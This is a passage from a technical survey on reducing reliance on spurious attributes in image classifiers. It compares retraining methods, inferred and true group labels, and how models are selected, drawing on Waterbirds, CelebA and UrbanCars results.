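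Using fewer images helps most when checking the inferred groups. Half the validation set contains about 1,437 blond women and 91 blond men. If 5% of the tags are wrong at random, the inferred group of blond men has about 158 images, 72 of them of women. A person could look through these in a few minutes and remove the women. With the same error rate, the group from the training set would have about 2,460 images to check.

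Subsampling adds variance because each refit uses only a few hundred images. DFR reduces this variance by averaging ten refits, each with a different sample of majority examples. But every refit uses the whole smallest group, so averaging doesn't remove the effect of wrong tags in that group.

A network also produces poor features for images it has already trained on. In figures collected by Kim, Oh and Kwak (2025) in *GroupCoOp*, DFR reached 88.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA when it refit the last layer on validation images, but only 80.7% when it used training images. On a version of CelebA where both age and gender are spurious attributes, refitting on training images gave 12.3%, no better than ordinary training, while retraining the whole network with upsampled groups gave 71.5%. That gap could come from the reused images, from mixed features or from both.

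This problem does not arise when the feature network was never trained on the task. PfR can therefore fit its linear classifier to CLIP's features of the training images, but it then needs tags for the whole training set.

### Tuning prompts on a frozen model

Prompt tuning keeps a vision-language model fixed and learns a few vectors that replace words in its text prompts. *Controllable Prompt Tuning for Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (Phan et al., 2024) combined prompt tuning with group balancing and trained only 0.4% of the parameters. By 2025, several methods combined the two using inferred groups.

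Prompt tuning is closer to last-layer retraining than to full fine-tuning, because it leaves the image features fixed and changes only the text vectors, which act as the classifier's weights. Unlike in last-layer retraining, these weights must be ones the text encoder can produce.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, use the same CLIP model for tagging and classification. After tagging the images with prompts, as PfR does, their method, DPT, learns six or twelve prompt vectors, giving each example in group $g$ a weight of

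$$w_g \propto \frac{1}{N_g}\, e^{\eta (1 - \bar p_g)}$$

where $N_g$ is the group's size and $\bar p_g$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. With $\eta = 5$, a group with an average of 0.6 gets 4.5 times the weight of an equally large group with an average of 0.9. A further step makes the classes count equally.

The next table shows DPT's worst-group accuracy when only the source of the groups changes.

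| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP tags | 86.5 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| True groups | 87.1 | 88.3 | 92.3 |
| Clusters of image features | 47.8 | 83.9 | 92.3 |
| Errors of an ordinary classifier | 63.2 | 55.6 | 91.6 |

CLIP's tags worked almost as well as true groups on Waterbirds, even though 28% of them were wrong in the group it tagged least accurately. MetaShift is a poor test, because the clusters did as well as true groups even though only 13.3% of their tags were right in their worst group. DPT also used inferred groups for validation, so its first row required no true group labels.

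GroupCoOp learns a separate prompt for each group and gives an image the class of the group whose prompt fits it best. Kim, Oh and Kwak inferred the groups with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features of a validation set with true group labels, so the method still needs annotation. When the classifier is unsure, the image gets a random attribute value. With a CLIP ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 84.9% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, compared with 86.1% and 90.4% when true group labels were used.

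PPA removes class information from CLIP's vectors to find minority examples, then trains a linear layer to predict the groups. For an inferred group $g$ with share $\beta_g$ of the data, it adds $\tau \ln \beta_g$ to the group's score $h_g(x)$ during training. This term is higher for larger groups, so the layer does not have to learn to favor them. At test time, PPA drops the term and adds up the scores of each class's groups.

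Zhu and colleagues present this as the classifier with the lowest possible average error across groups, but their proof has a gap. The optimal rule adds up $e^{h_g}$, not $h_g$, and the two sums can give different predictions. If the waterbird groups score 3 and −5 and the landbird groups both score 0, adding the scores gives "landbird" and adding the exponentials gives "waterbird". The method still works well in practice, reaching 84.3% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA, compared with 86.8% and 91.5% with true group labels.

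The evidence that prompts are better than a plain linear layer is weak. In GroupCoOp's tests on full datasets, prompts added less than a point. With 5% of the Waterbirds training data, which left three images in the smallest group, prompts reached 67.7% and a linear layer 64.2%. The spread between runs differed more clearly, at 0.9 points for prompts and 5.3 for the linear layer. Zhu and colleagues found that the linear layer beat prompts in five of six comparisons. Prompt tuning may therefore be most useful when tags are scarce.

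### Comparisons that use the same groups

The pipelines' published scores cannot settle how much of a network to retrain, because the pipelines differ in several other ways.

| Pipeline | Network | Part retrained | Data with tags | Retraining method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2T | ResNet-50 | Every layer | Training set | Group DRO |
| PfR | CLIP, fixed | One linear classifier | Training set | Group DRO |
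| LADDER | ResNet-50, already trained on the task | One last layer per hypothesis | Validation set | Balanced subsets |

Their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds are within a point of one another, but the choice may still matter, because LADDER benefits from the balanced backgrounds in the validation set and PfR from CLIP's pretraining. Reported results can also differ widely for the same method. For DFR on a fixed CLIP ViT-L/14, Kim, Oh and Kwak report at most 66.5% on Waterbirds, while Zhu and colleagues report 89.7%.

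A clean test would vary only which layers are retrained and keep the inferred groups and the starting network fixed. No published comparison on images appears to do this with groups inferred from a description of a model's failures. The closest is an appendix table by Zhu and colleagues, but the groups in it are inferred from a classifier's errors.

| Part trained with PPA | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
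|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Small two-layer network on fixed features | 83.4 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| Whole network | 83.7 | 91.8 | 89.5 |

Full fine-tuning and retraining only the linear layer differ by at most 1.3 points. On MetaShift, that is less than one photograph if the worst group is the 65 outdoor cats. Zhu and colleagues do not describe the full fine-tuning run, so it is unclear whether they tuned it as carefully as the linear layer or kept the same groups. They also selected all the models using true group labels on the validation set.

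For text, however, Ravuru and Srivastava's results with UNMASK favor retraining the whole network. On MultiNLI, refitting BERT's last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 37.9%, while retraining the whole network gave 68.6%. The two runs may have differed in more than the layers retrained. BERT's features alone are unlikely to explain the 37.9%, because LaBonte and colleagues got 70.8% on MultiNLI by refitting BERT's last layer with true group labels.

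## What happens when the description names the wrong attribute or misses one?

Retraining can only correct for the attribute that the group labels record, no matter how much of the network it changes. If the description omits the harmful attribute or names the wrong one, the labels do not identify which examples need more weight, even when every example is tagged correctly. Group DRO can often compensate for tagging errors, which put some examples in the wrong group.

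Suppose the labels record an attribute $b$, but the harmful attribute is $a$. Weighting the groups $(y, b)$ gives class $y$ the following share of each value of $a$:

$$P_w(a \mid y) = \sum_b w(b \mid y)\, P(a \mid y, b)$$

If $b$ is unrelated to $a$ within each class, then $P(a \mid y, b) = P(a \mid y)$, and the sum equals $P(a \mid y)$ whatever the weights. For example, even perfectly balancing Waterbirds by whether the bird faces left or right would leave 95% of the waterbirds on water backgrounds.

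In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) tested group DRO on badly chosen groups. They split CelebA into one group in which all the men had dark hair and another in which all the women did, so no weighting of the two could make the four combinations of hair colour and gender equally common. Group DRO reached 42.9% worst-group accuracy with these groups, compared with 40.1% for ordinary training and 86.1% for group DRO with the true groups. Their method, which also gives more weight to high-loss examples within each group, reached 82.9% with the same bad groups, although they tuned it with true validation groups. The test was harsher than a typical description error because the groups also mixed the two classes.

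### One attribute named, one missed

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 images of waterbirds and 1,000 of landbirds. The background matches the class in 90% of the images. A watermark that appears mostly on waterbird images also matches the class 90% of the time. The classifier can also use the bird itself, which it identifies correctly 85% of the time. The three cues are independent within each class.

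The best classifier adds up the log-odds of its cues. The background and the watermark each contribute $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, and the bird contributes $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$. A misleading cue counts against the correct class. If the description names the background but misses the watermark, balancing the backgrounds within each class reduces the background's contribution to zero and leaves the watermark's at 2.20.

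| Misleading attribute | Images per class | Share of weight after balancing | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 810 | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Background only | 90 | 45% | 85% | 100% |
| Watermark only | 90 | 5% | 85% | 0% |
| Both | 10 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

When only the watermark was misleading, the background previously cancelled it out, so the prediction depended on the bird. Without the background, the watermark outweighs even a correctly read bird, because 1.73 − 2.20 is negative. Balancing both attributes would give 85% accuracy in every row.

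*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a general version of this result for a linear model. Alavi randomizes an attribute by editing images instead of reweighting them, but both methods give the same proportions in this example. In the linear model, correcting for one more attribute never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in groups where that attribute had helped the classifier.

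The proof also shows that a description can miss some attributes, as long as the class's own cue outweighs all the missed attributes combined. If the classifier could read the bird correctly 95% of the time, that cue would have a weight of 2.94, and naming only the background would raise worst-group accuracy from 0% to 95%.

Real attributes are rarely independent. According to *DDB* (2025), blond hair in CelebA is also correlated with long and wavy hair. Giving blond men more weight should also give more weight to blond people with short hair, so naming gender probably corrects for part of the correlation with hair length too. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) examines seven possible spurious attributes in CelebA, including beards, lipstick and heavy makeup, several of which could serve as rough substitutes for gender.

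Balancing one variable can also make another less balanced, as *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) proves. Suppose one of two classes makes up a quarter of the data and all its examples have some attribute, while a third of the examples in the other class have it. Half of all examples then have the attribute, and balancing the classes raises that to two thirds.

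### Whac-A-Mole on UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars, to study this problem. The spurious attributes are the background and a second object. Each matches the class in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

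They then trained classifiers with true labels for one attribute or for both. Using labels for only one attribute simulates a perfect tagger given an incomplete description. They report how far accuracy falls below the average on the training proportions, and the table converts these gaps into percentage accuracies.

| Method | Attribute labels used | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
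|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group DRO | Both | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Subsampling | Background | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Subsampling | Both | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| DFR | Background | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| DFR | Object | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |
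| DFR | Both | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |

Every method given labels for one attribute did better on that attribute and worse on the other. Accuracy still rose on the images where both attributes were unusual, as it did in Alavi's model.

A developer who grouped images only by background might not notice that group DRO lowered accuracy on unusual objects from 86.4% to 69.1%. On new data with the same proportions as the training data, they would see accuracy on unusual backgrounds rise from about 80% to 89%, and the group averages would hide the drop on unusual objects.

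A classifier's errors may not reveal both attributes either. In *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out that most methods for finding failing subgroups assume there is only one. On UrbanCars, the network's predictions after one pass through the data matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT improved accuracy on unusual backgrounds when it collected errors after the first pass, and on unusual objects when it collected them after the second. Each time, accuracy on the other attribute fell below that of ordinary training. B2T and LADDER also start from errors, so their descriptions may depend on when training stopped.

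Later studies found similar effects. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with watermarks and used exact edits to randomize one attribute at a time. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. This was a much smaller drop than on UrbanCars, probably because the network already recognized the birds well. Randomizing the background also raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, and randomizing both attributes raised it to 98.2%.

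Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*, tested a missed attribute on real photographs. The task in their dataset, MultiCelebA, is to predict whether a face has high cheekbones, which is spuriously correlated with gender, age and a slightly open mouth. Group DRO with labels for gender and age reached 74.6% accuracy on faces that went against both of those correlations, but only 61.4% on faces that also went against the mouth correlation. Ordinary training reached 11.1% on this last group, so naming two of the three attributes still helped a great deal.

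Results on UrbanCars have improved. Kim, Kang and colleagues used labels for both attributes and reached 87.6% accuracy on images where both were unusual. Alavi reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% for DFR and 88.5% for *ShortcutProbe* (2025), which looks for shortcuts in the network's features without naming them.

The UrbanCars validation set, like that of Waterbirds, is balanced, so refitting a classifier on it removes both correlations even if nobody has named either one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues refitted DFR on training images instead, which probably explains their score of only 44.5%. The balanced validation set may account for much of LADDER's 88.4% on the hardest images.

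### More attributes, smaller groups

Naming every attribute creates a different problem. With $M$ attributes, the number of groups is

$$K = |\mathcal{Y}| \times |A_1| \times \dots \times |A_M|$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes and $|A_m|$ the number of values of attribute $m$. The table applies the UrbanCars proportions to a class of 4,000 images. Its last column gives the precision of the smallest inferred group if a tagger makes 5% random errors on each attribute.

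| Attributes | Groups, two classes | Images in the smallest group | Precision of the inferred group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 25% |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 | 12.5% |

Balancing eight groups by subsampling keeps only 80 of the 8,000 training images, which helps explain why subsampling with both sets of labels did poorly even on ordinary images. A third attribute would leave some groups empty. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues note in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) that reweighting cannot help a group with no training examples, and that no realistic dataset covers every combination of attributes.

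One way around this is to train a separate last layer for each attribute, as LADDER does. Li, Evtimov and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble trains each layer on images with one attribute swapped, then uses another classifier to weight the layers for each test image. It reached 90.8% on images where both attributes were unusual, but only 54.0% when the network's features stayed fixed. Each layer can also have the Whac-A-Mole problem itself. In the example with birds and watermarks, a layer balanced by background and one balanced by watermark both misclassify every image on which both attributes are misleading, so averaging them does not help.

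Another option is to find and correct one attribute at a time, keeping the earlier corrections in place. Alavi's method, PEEL, edits images and measures how much the classifier's output changes. In theory, this finds the most influential attributes first. In one run on the watermarked birds, PEEL found the watermark only after the background had been corrected. The search can stop too early if it checks only for changed predictions, because when several attributes point to the same class, changing one may not change the prediction. In a test with eight planted attributes, checking only for changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, whereas measuring changes in the classifier's score found all eight.

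Overlapping groups keep the number of groups down. *ViG-Bias* (2024) defines each group by one class and one attribute, so an image can belong to several. For the seven CelebA attributes, two classes would then need 28 groups instead of 256. Each image's weight can be the product of its weights for the separate attributes. In the worked example, an image on which both attributes are misleading gets a weight of 5 × 5 = 25, and all four rows of the table have equal total weight. But the ten images with this weight then make up a quarter of the class's total, and a large network could memorize them.

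Kim, Kang and colleagues instead group images by whether each attribute has its usual value for the class, so two attributes make four groups however many classes there are. This grouping, combined with their own method of setting the weights, raised accuracy on MultiCelebA's hardest faces to 82.6%, from 74.6% with ordinary group DRO. When group DRO used the new grouping without their weighting method, accuracy fell to 71.8%.

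Like PPA, the method of Tsirigotis and colleagues adds a term to the scores during training and drops it at test time. It does not weight the groups. For each class $y$ the term is $\log P(y \mid z)$, where $z$ is the value of the spurious attribute, so the network does not have to learn the correlation. The method takes $z$ from the predictions of a biased classifier. Of the methods they tested, only this one consistently beat ordinary training when some combinations of class and attribute were missing from the training data.

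### Words that are too narrow, too broad or about the class

A description can also be partly right, as with B2T's keyword "bamboo", which covers only some of the forests in Waterbirds. Suppose half of the land backgrounds are bamboo, and a tagger labels only those as bamboo. Balancing each class by this tag would give images with land backgrounds 51% of the weight among waterbirds, but still 95% among landbirds, because most landbirds without bamboo are in other forests. If the classes count equally, a water background would still indicate a waterbird 91% of the time, down from 95%.

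How much harm a narrow word does depends on the tagging method. If CLIP tags each image as either "bamboo" or "lake", it will probably tag other forests as "bamboo" too, which gives nearly the right groups. A similarity threshold for "bamboo" alone, as in Clarify, is more likely to miss those other forests.

A description that is too broad, such as "outdoors", fits lakes and forests alike, so retraining would only balance the classes.

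Describing the class is worse, because balancing then removes a legitimate feature. If someone in the worked example named webbed feet and balanced the images by them, the classifier would lose the bird as a cue and have only the background and watermark. Its accuracy would fall from 85% to 50% when one of these was misleading, and stay at zero when both were. Real birds have other features, so the loss would usually be smaller. B2T's keyword "goat" for bighorn sheep was a mild case of describing the class.

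### How often do automatic descriptions find the attribute?

Alavi tested how often a version of PEEL that writes its own descriptions finds the known attribute. This version captions images that are difficult for the classifier and images that the classifier labels confidently, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses. Using keywords chosen in advance, Alavi counted the attribute as found on four of five benchmarks under a lenient rule and on two under a strict one. Most of the difference came from how the rules treated plurals. On one benchmark, the system produced "lush, tropical background", which did not match the keywords but may well be a fair description. These benchmarks are familiar and their attributes are easy to name, so the success rate on new data could be lower.

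On CelebA, the system identified the right attribute, gender, but failed to improve worst-group accuracy because a quality check rejected the edits that changed gender. This left only "beard" and an irrelevant hypothesis in one run, and nothing in the other two. Worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training and 87.6% for group DRO with true labels. Tagging would probably have worked better here, because CLIP can recognize gender in these photographs and no edits would be needed.

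The system's test of its own hypotheses was also too lenient at first. Alavi tried 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one background with another of the same type, and the test accepted ten of them as evidence of a spurious attribute. It accepted none once it required a larger effect than a placebo edit produced. Before anyone retrains a classifier on a description, they therefore need to compare the effect of changing the described attribute with the effects of similar but irrelevant changes.

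## How fair are comparisons between inferred and true group labels?

Published comparisons between inferred and true group labels are often uneven. Many methods that fit a classifier without true group labels still use them to choose the training settings, the stopping point or the final model. Papers also start from different networks and tune their baselines with varying care. These differences can change worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by six points, while the reported gap between inferred and true labels is often under three.

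### Where true labels are still used

Papers often describe a method as free of group annotations if it needs none for the training set, even if it needs them for the whole validation set, which has 19,867 images in CelebA.

True labels can also guide training without the classifier fitting the labelled examples. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, hold out a tenth of the training data, which has no group labels. Their method, GSR, adjusts the weight of each held-out example until a last layer trained on the weighted examples does well on every group in half of the group-labelled validation set. They use the other half to choose the final model. Using the same images for both led to overfitting.

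The next table shows where each method uses true group labels. Two of the methods, uLA and Evidential Alignment, use none. uLA is the score-adjusting method of Tsirigotis and colleagues, and Evidential Alignment comes from *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025). A dash marks an unconfirmed use.

| Method | True labels for fitting | True labels for choosing the model |
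|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training set | Validation set |
| DFR | Validation set | Validation set |
| SSA | Validation set, or part of it | Validation set, or part of it |
| GSR | Half of the validation set | Other half |
| JTT, SELF, TLDR, PPA | None | Validation set |
| B2T | None | Probably the validation set |
| PfR, LADDER | None | – |
| LBC, DPT, uLA | None | None (caption words or inferred groups) |
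| Evidential Alignment | None | None (accuracy on the worst class) |
| SAGE | None | None stated |

Published tables sometimes misstate whether a method uses group labels. Qiao and colleagues list SELF as using none, although it uses them for tuning. The error is more serious for Learning from Failure (LfF), which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network finds hard. Ye and colleagues list its CelebA score of 77.2% among methods that use no group labels, but *SAGE* lists the same score under methods that use validation group labels and gives 24.4% for LfF without them.

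Group information can also enter a method through training settings taken from earlier work. The SAGE method groups images of each class by their CLIP features, generates new images for the rare clusters and refits the last layer on a balanced set of generated images. It uses no group labels, but it takes the classifier's training settings from Sagawa and colleagues, who chose theirs with true groups. In a test of the refitting step alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.1%, 88.6% or 85.9%, depending on the number of images generated per cluster, and the paper gives no rule for choosing this number without group labels.

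### How much the choice of model matters

The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA, in per cent, when researchers chose the model with and without true groups.

| Method | Chosen without true groups | Chosen with true groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.2 | 77.8 |
| JTT | 40.6 | 81.1 |
| LfF | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| LBC, using caption words | 81.2 | 87.4 |

The two figures for ordinary training come from different papers, so part of the gap between them may reflect a wider search over settings. But tuning with true group labels seems to account for most of the apparent gains of JTT and LfF on this dataset. Comparing JTT tuned with true labels to a pipeline tuned without them would therefore mostly measure the difference in tuning.

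Some methods depend much less on true group labels for model selection. BAM, which gives more weight to examples that a bias-amplified network misclassifies, can select a model by how similar its accuracy is across classes. Ye and colleagues found that this gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 71.2% when they used true group labels for selection. On CivilComments, both versions reached 79.3%.

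### Choosing by inferred groups

Tsirigotis and colleagues use one biased classifier both to train uLA and to choose its final version:

1. Fit a linear classifier to features from a pretrained network, without changing the features. This simple classifier tends to rely on the spurious attribute.
2. Divide the validation set by true class $y$ and by the biased classifier's prediction $\hat b$.
3. Choose the model $f$ with the highest accuracy on the worst of these groups:

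$$\min_{y,\hat b}\; P\big(f(x) = y \mid y, \hat b\big)$$

Waterbirds that the biased classifier misclassifies as landbirds are mostly on land, so their group serves as a proxy for the minority group. For tasks with many classes, the method averages over the groups instead of using the worst one.

The biased classifier must not be too accurate. If it classified every validation image correctly, $\hat b$ would always equal $y$, and the rule would only measure accuracy on each class. On a version of CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) with a planted spurious attribute, the rule's scores correlated at 0.82 with true group-balanced test accuracy. The correlation was 0.69 when the biased classifier was a fully trained network, though the confidence intervals overlap.

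uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without using true group labels at any stage. The CelebA result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. A related method that adjusts scores similarly but uses true group labels to choose its model reached 90.5% and 88.1%.

Tsirigotis and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. They trained with true and with inferred attribute values, using the same pretraining and method, and used true groups to choose the model in both cases. The gap between the two was small on CelebA and the CIFAR-10 data, but large on photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects, where some combinations of shape and colour never appeared in training.

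### Choosing by the worst class

Evidential Alignment uses half of the validation set for refitting and the other half for choosing the model. It needs only class labels:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, then keep its features fixed.
2. Train a last layer that gives each of the $K$ classes an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $(e_k + 1)/S$, where $S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$, and the model's uncertainty is $u = K/S$.
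3. Refit the last layer with balanced classes. Correctly classified examples get a weight of 1 and misclassified ones a weight of $u$.
4. Choose the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class.

Ye and colleagues describe step 3 as giving misclassified examples more weight, but the formula gives them less, because $S$ is at least $K$ and so $u$ can't exceed 1. With two classes and evidence of 3 and 1, $S$ is 6 and $u$ is 0.33, so a misclassified example would count a third as much as a correct one. Confident errors, such as a waterbird that the classifier mistakes for a landbird because of a forest background, would count least, even though these are the examples that matter. The code may use a different rule from the paper.

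The method still works, though simpler causes could explain its results on some datasets. It reached 92.2% on Waterbirds and 80.2% on CivilComments, about the same as the 92.6% and 80.4% that LaBonte and colleagues got by refitting the last layer with balanced classes alone. On CelebA and MultiNLI it reached 84.4% and 74.5%, about ten points better than class balancing, so something else in the method must help there. Ye and colleagues credit the penalties that keep the layer from becoming overconfident or changing too much.

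The balanced backgrounds of the Waterbirds validation set also help. Worst-group accuracy fell to 83.0% when Ye and colleagues refitted the layer on a tenth of that set, about 120 images.

Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy is convenient, but it can miss a failing minority group. Blond men make up 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set, so a classifier could misclassify all of them and still get 94% of the class right. The rule may work on CelebA because blond people are rare in the training data, and a classifier that recognizes more of them usually recognizes more of the men. Ye and colleagues say they tested this rule along with average and worst-group accuracy, but they don't publish a comparison.

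The table gives worst-group accuracy for methods that use no true group labels and, for reference, two methods that do. The figures for uLA and Evidential Alignment come from their own papers, and the rest come from *SAGE*. MaskTune hides the parts of an image that a first model relied on most and continues training on what is left.

| Method | True group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
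| DFR | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| uLA | None | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Evidential Alignment | None | 92.2 | 84.4 |
| SAGE | None | 89.5 | 85.7 |

The SAGE paper claims the best results among methods without group labels or a curated validation set, but its comparison leaves out uLA and Evidential Alignment. Evidential Alignment beats SAGE by 2.7 points on Waterbirds, though the balanced validation set helps it there. On CelebA, uLA leads SAGE by 0.8 points, which is well within its spread.

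### Why scores from different papers do not line up

Group DRO with true labels should be a fixed reference point, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varies from paper to paper:

| Published with | Network | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER | ResNet-50 | 69.1 | 87.1 |
| B2T | ResNet-50 | 62.6 | 89.9 |
| SAGE | ResNet-50 | 73.2 | 89.9 |
| GSR | ResNet-50 | 74.9 | 91.4 |
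| PfR | Linear classifier on CLIP features | 70.7 | 93.2 |

LADDER, B2T and PfR score within a point of one another, so LADDER looks better than true labels and PfR looks worse mostly because of this true-label baseline.

The starting network is one cause of differences in worst-group accuracy. Ye and colleagues trained the same vision transformer from two sets of weights, one pretrained on a smaller dataset and one on a larger dataset. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 49.4% for the smaller dataset and 69.9% for the larger. After Evidential Alignment, the two were almost equal, at 86.4% and 86.8%, but both were still more than five points below a ResNet-50.

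Tuning and implementation also matter, since the four ResNet-50 results for group DRO differ by up to 4.3 points, and a simplified baseline can score much lower than the full method. *SAGE* compares refitting on generated images with refitting on real images balanced by true groups. On CelebA, the generated images gave 82.6% and the real ones 62.8%, but DFR's published score with true groups is 88.3%. The real-image baseline was a simplified version of DFR that used one random subset instead of averaging over several and left out the penalty on large weights. The 20-point lead is therefore weak evidence of how generated images compare with the full DFR method.

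Papers sometimes use different versions of the same dataset, as B2T and SAGE do with MetaShift. In SAGE's version, the training cats are on sofas and beds, the training dogs are with benches and bikes, and every test animal is with a shelf. Each class therefore has one test group, so "worst-group accuracy" is the lower of the two class accuracies.

### The same classifiers with true and inferred labels

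Delzer and Bender avoided many of these problems by correcting the same biased classifiers twice, once with true group labels and once with inferred ones. They deliberately made the task hard by limiting most of their datasets to 800 training images, with eight in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with two in each.

Delzer and Bender inferred the groups without language, using a method called SpRAy. It computes a heatmap for each image that shows which parts influenced the classifier, then arranges similar heatmaps into clusters. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they outlined the clusters by hand.

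Each dataset in the table has a different spurious attribute. In Squares, the class is the brightness of a small square and the attribute is the brightness of the background. Smiling uses faces with a watermark that is darker for one class. Camelyon17 contains tissue samples whose colour depends on the hospital, and Follicles contains ovarian follicles whose size correlates with their stage of growth. Precision is the percentage of examples in each inferred minority group that truly belong to it, and the other columns give worst-group accuracy, also as a percentage.

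| Dataset | Precision | Before | DFR, true | DFR, inferred | Group DRO, true | Group DRO, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minority groups | 100 and 82 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Squares, one minority group | 100 | 12.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| Smiling | 20 and 58 | 7.3 | 34.1 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 82 | 42.1 | 60.5 | 57.5 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Follicles | 76 and 63 | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 59.3 |

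On average, inferred labels lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.4 points for DFR and 2.5 for group DRO. But the average for group DRO includes a gain of 36 points on Smiling and a loss of 37 on Camelyon17. Wrong labels can't plausibly help that much, so part of the difference must come from the choice of model. Delzer and Bender chose models by average accuracy across groups, which changed much less than worst-group accuracy, so their worst-group figures are especially unstable.

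If a group has two validation images, a classifier's measured accuracy on it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A poor classifier that gets 40% of the group right has a 16% chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such classifiers, the chance that at least one gets both right is 97% if their errors are independent. A good classifier that gets 80% of the group right has a 36% chance of missing at least one.

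Two of their results show this problem. P-ClArC, a method that removes the attribute's direction from the network's features, reached an average group accuracy of 76.6% on Follicles with true labels and 78.3% with inferred ones. A slightly different version with true labels would have reached 81.1%, but it did not score best on the validation data. On Smiling, a related method reached 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with inferred ones. One of its 20 highest-ranked candidates trained with inferred labels would have done about as well as the true-label version, so the wrong labels did more harm in choosing the model than in training it.

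CFKD, which uses no group labels, had the highest average group accuracy of the five correction methods on six of the nine datasets. It edits images until the classifier changes its prediction, then uses a teacher to check whether the class has really changed. But the teacher here was a classifier trained on data with groups of equal size, so CFKD still used group information indirectly. DFR was at a disadvantage because it refitted the last layer on images that the network had already learned to classify almost perfectly.

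The comparison also leaves out four datasets on which SpRAy failed to produce usable groups, so it probably understates how much worse labels inferred this way perform than true labels.

### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would change only the group labels and keep the starting network, the retrained layers, the retraining method, the images and the number of settings tried the same. It would need four versions, because the labels used for training and the labels used for choosing the model can each be true or inferred. Changing only the training labels would show how much wrong labels harm the classifier, and changing only the labels used for choosing the model would show how much they harm that choice. A developer without annotations would get the version with inferred labels in both places.

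All four versions need to be tested on the same true groups, with enough images. An accuracy of 90% measured on 180 blond men has a standard error of 2.2 points, about as large as the gaps most of these papers discuss. Training more networks doesn't remove this error, because they are all tested on the same 180 photographs. Comparing the classifiers image by image reduces it, but few papers do this.

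The problem is worse for rarer groups. The CheXpert test set that Ye and colleagues used has 54 X-rays with no finding, divided into six groups by race and gender. Each group has nine on average, so a single X-ray can change a group's accuracy by 11 points.

### Easy attributes

Even a well-controlled comparison on Waterbirds or CelebA would only show how well inferred labels work for attributes that web-trained models such as CLIP recognize easily. The clusters in *SAGE* show how prominent gender is in CLIP's features. Although the clustering method wasn't told to look for gender, 98.2% of the faces in the average CelebA cluster have the same gender, compared with 58.0% if each class is treated as a single cluster. On Waterbirds, the clusters match the background 93.7% of the time, compared with 86.0% for whole classes.

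SpRAy, by contrast, could not recover gender in CelebA and often grouped the faces by background colour instead. Delzer and Bender write that they know of no broadly applicable alternative except labelling by hand. A text prompt would almost certainly have worked better for gender, but it is much less clear that one would work for a hospital's staining colours or for follicles close to the boundary between small and large.

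The medical experiments in LADDER and PfR come closer to such cases, but LADDER's experiments cover only one fixed group of patients, and PfR defines the test groups in its experiments by its own training tags. A more informative benchmark would use a technical attribute with expert labels for every test image and keep the training data's imbalance in the validation set.
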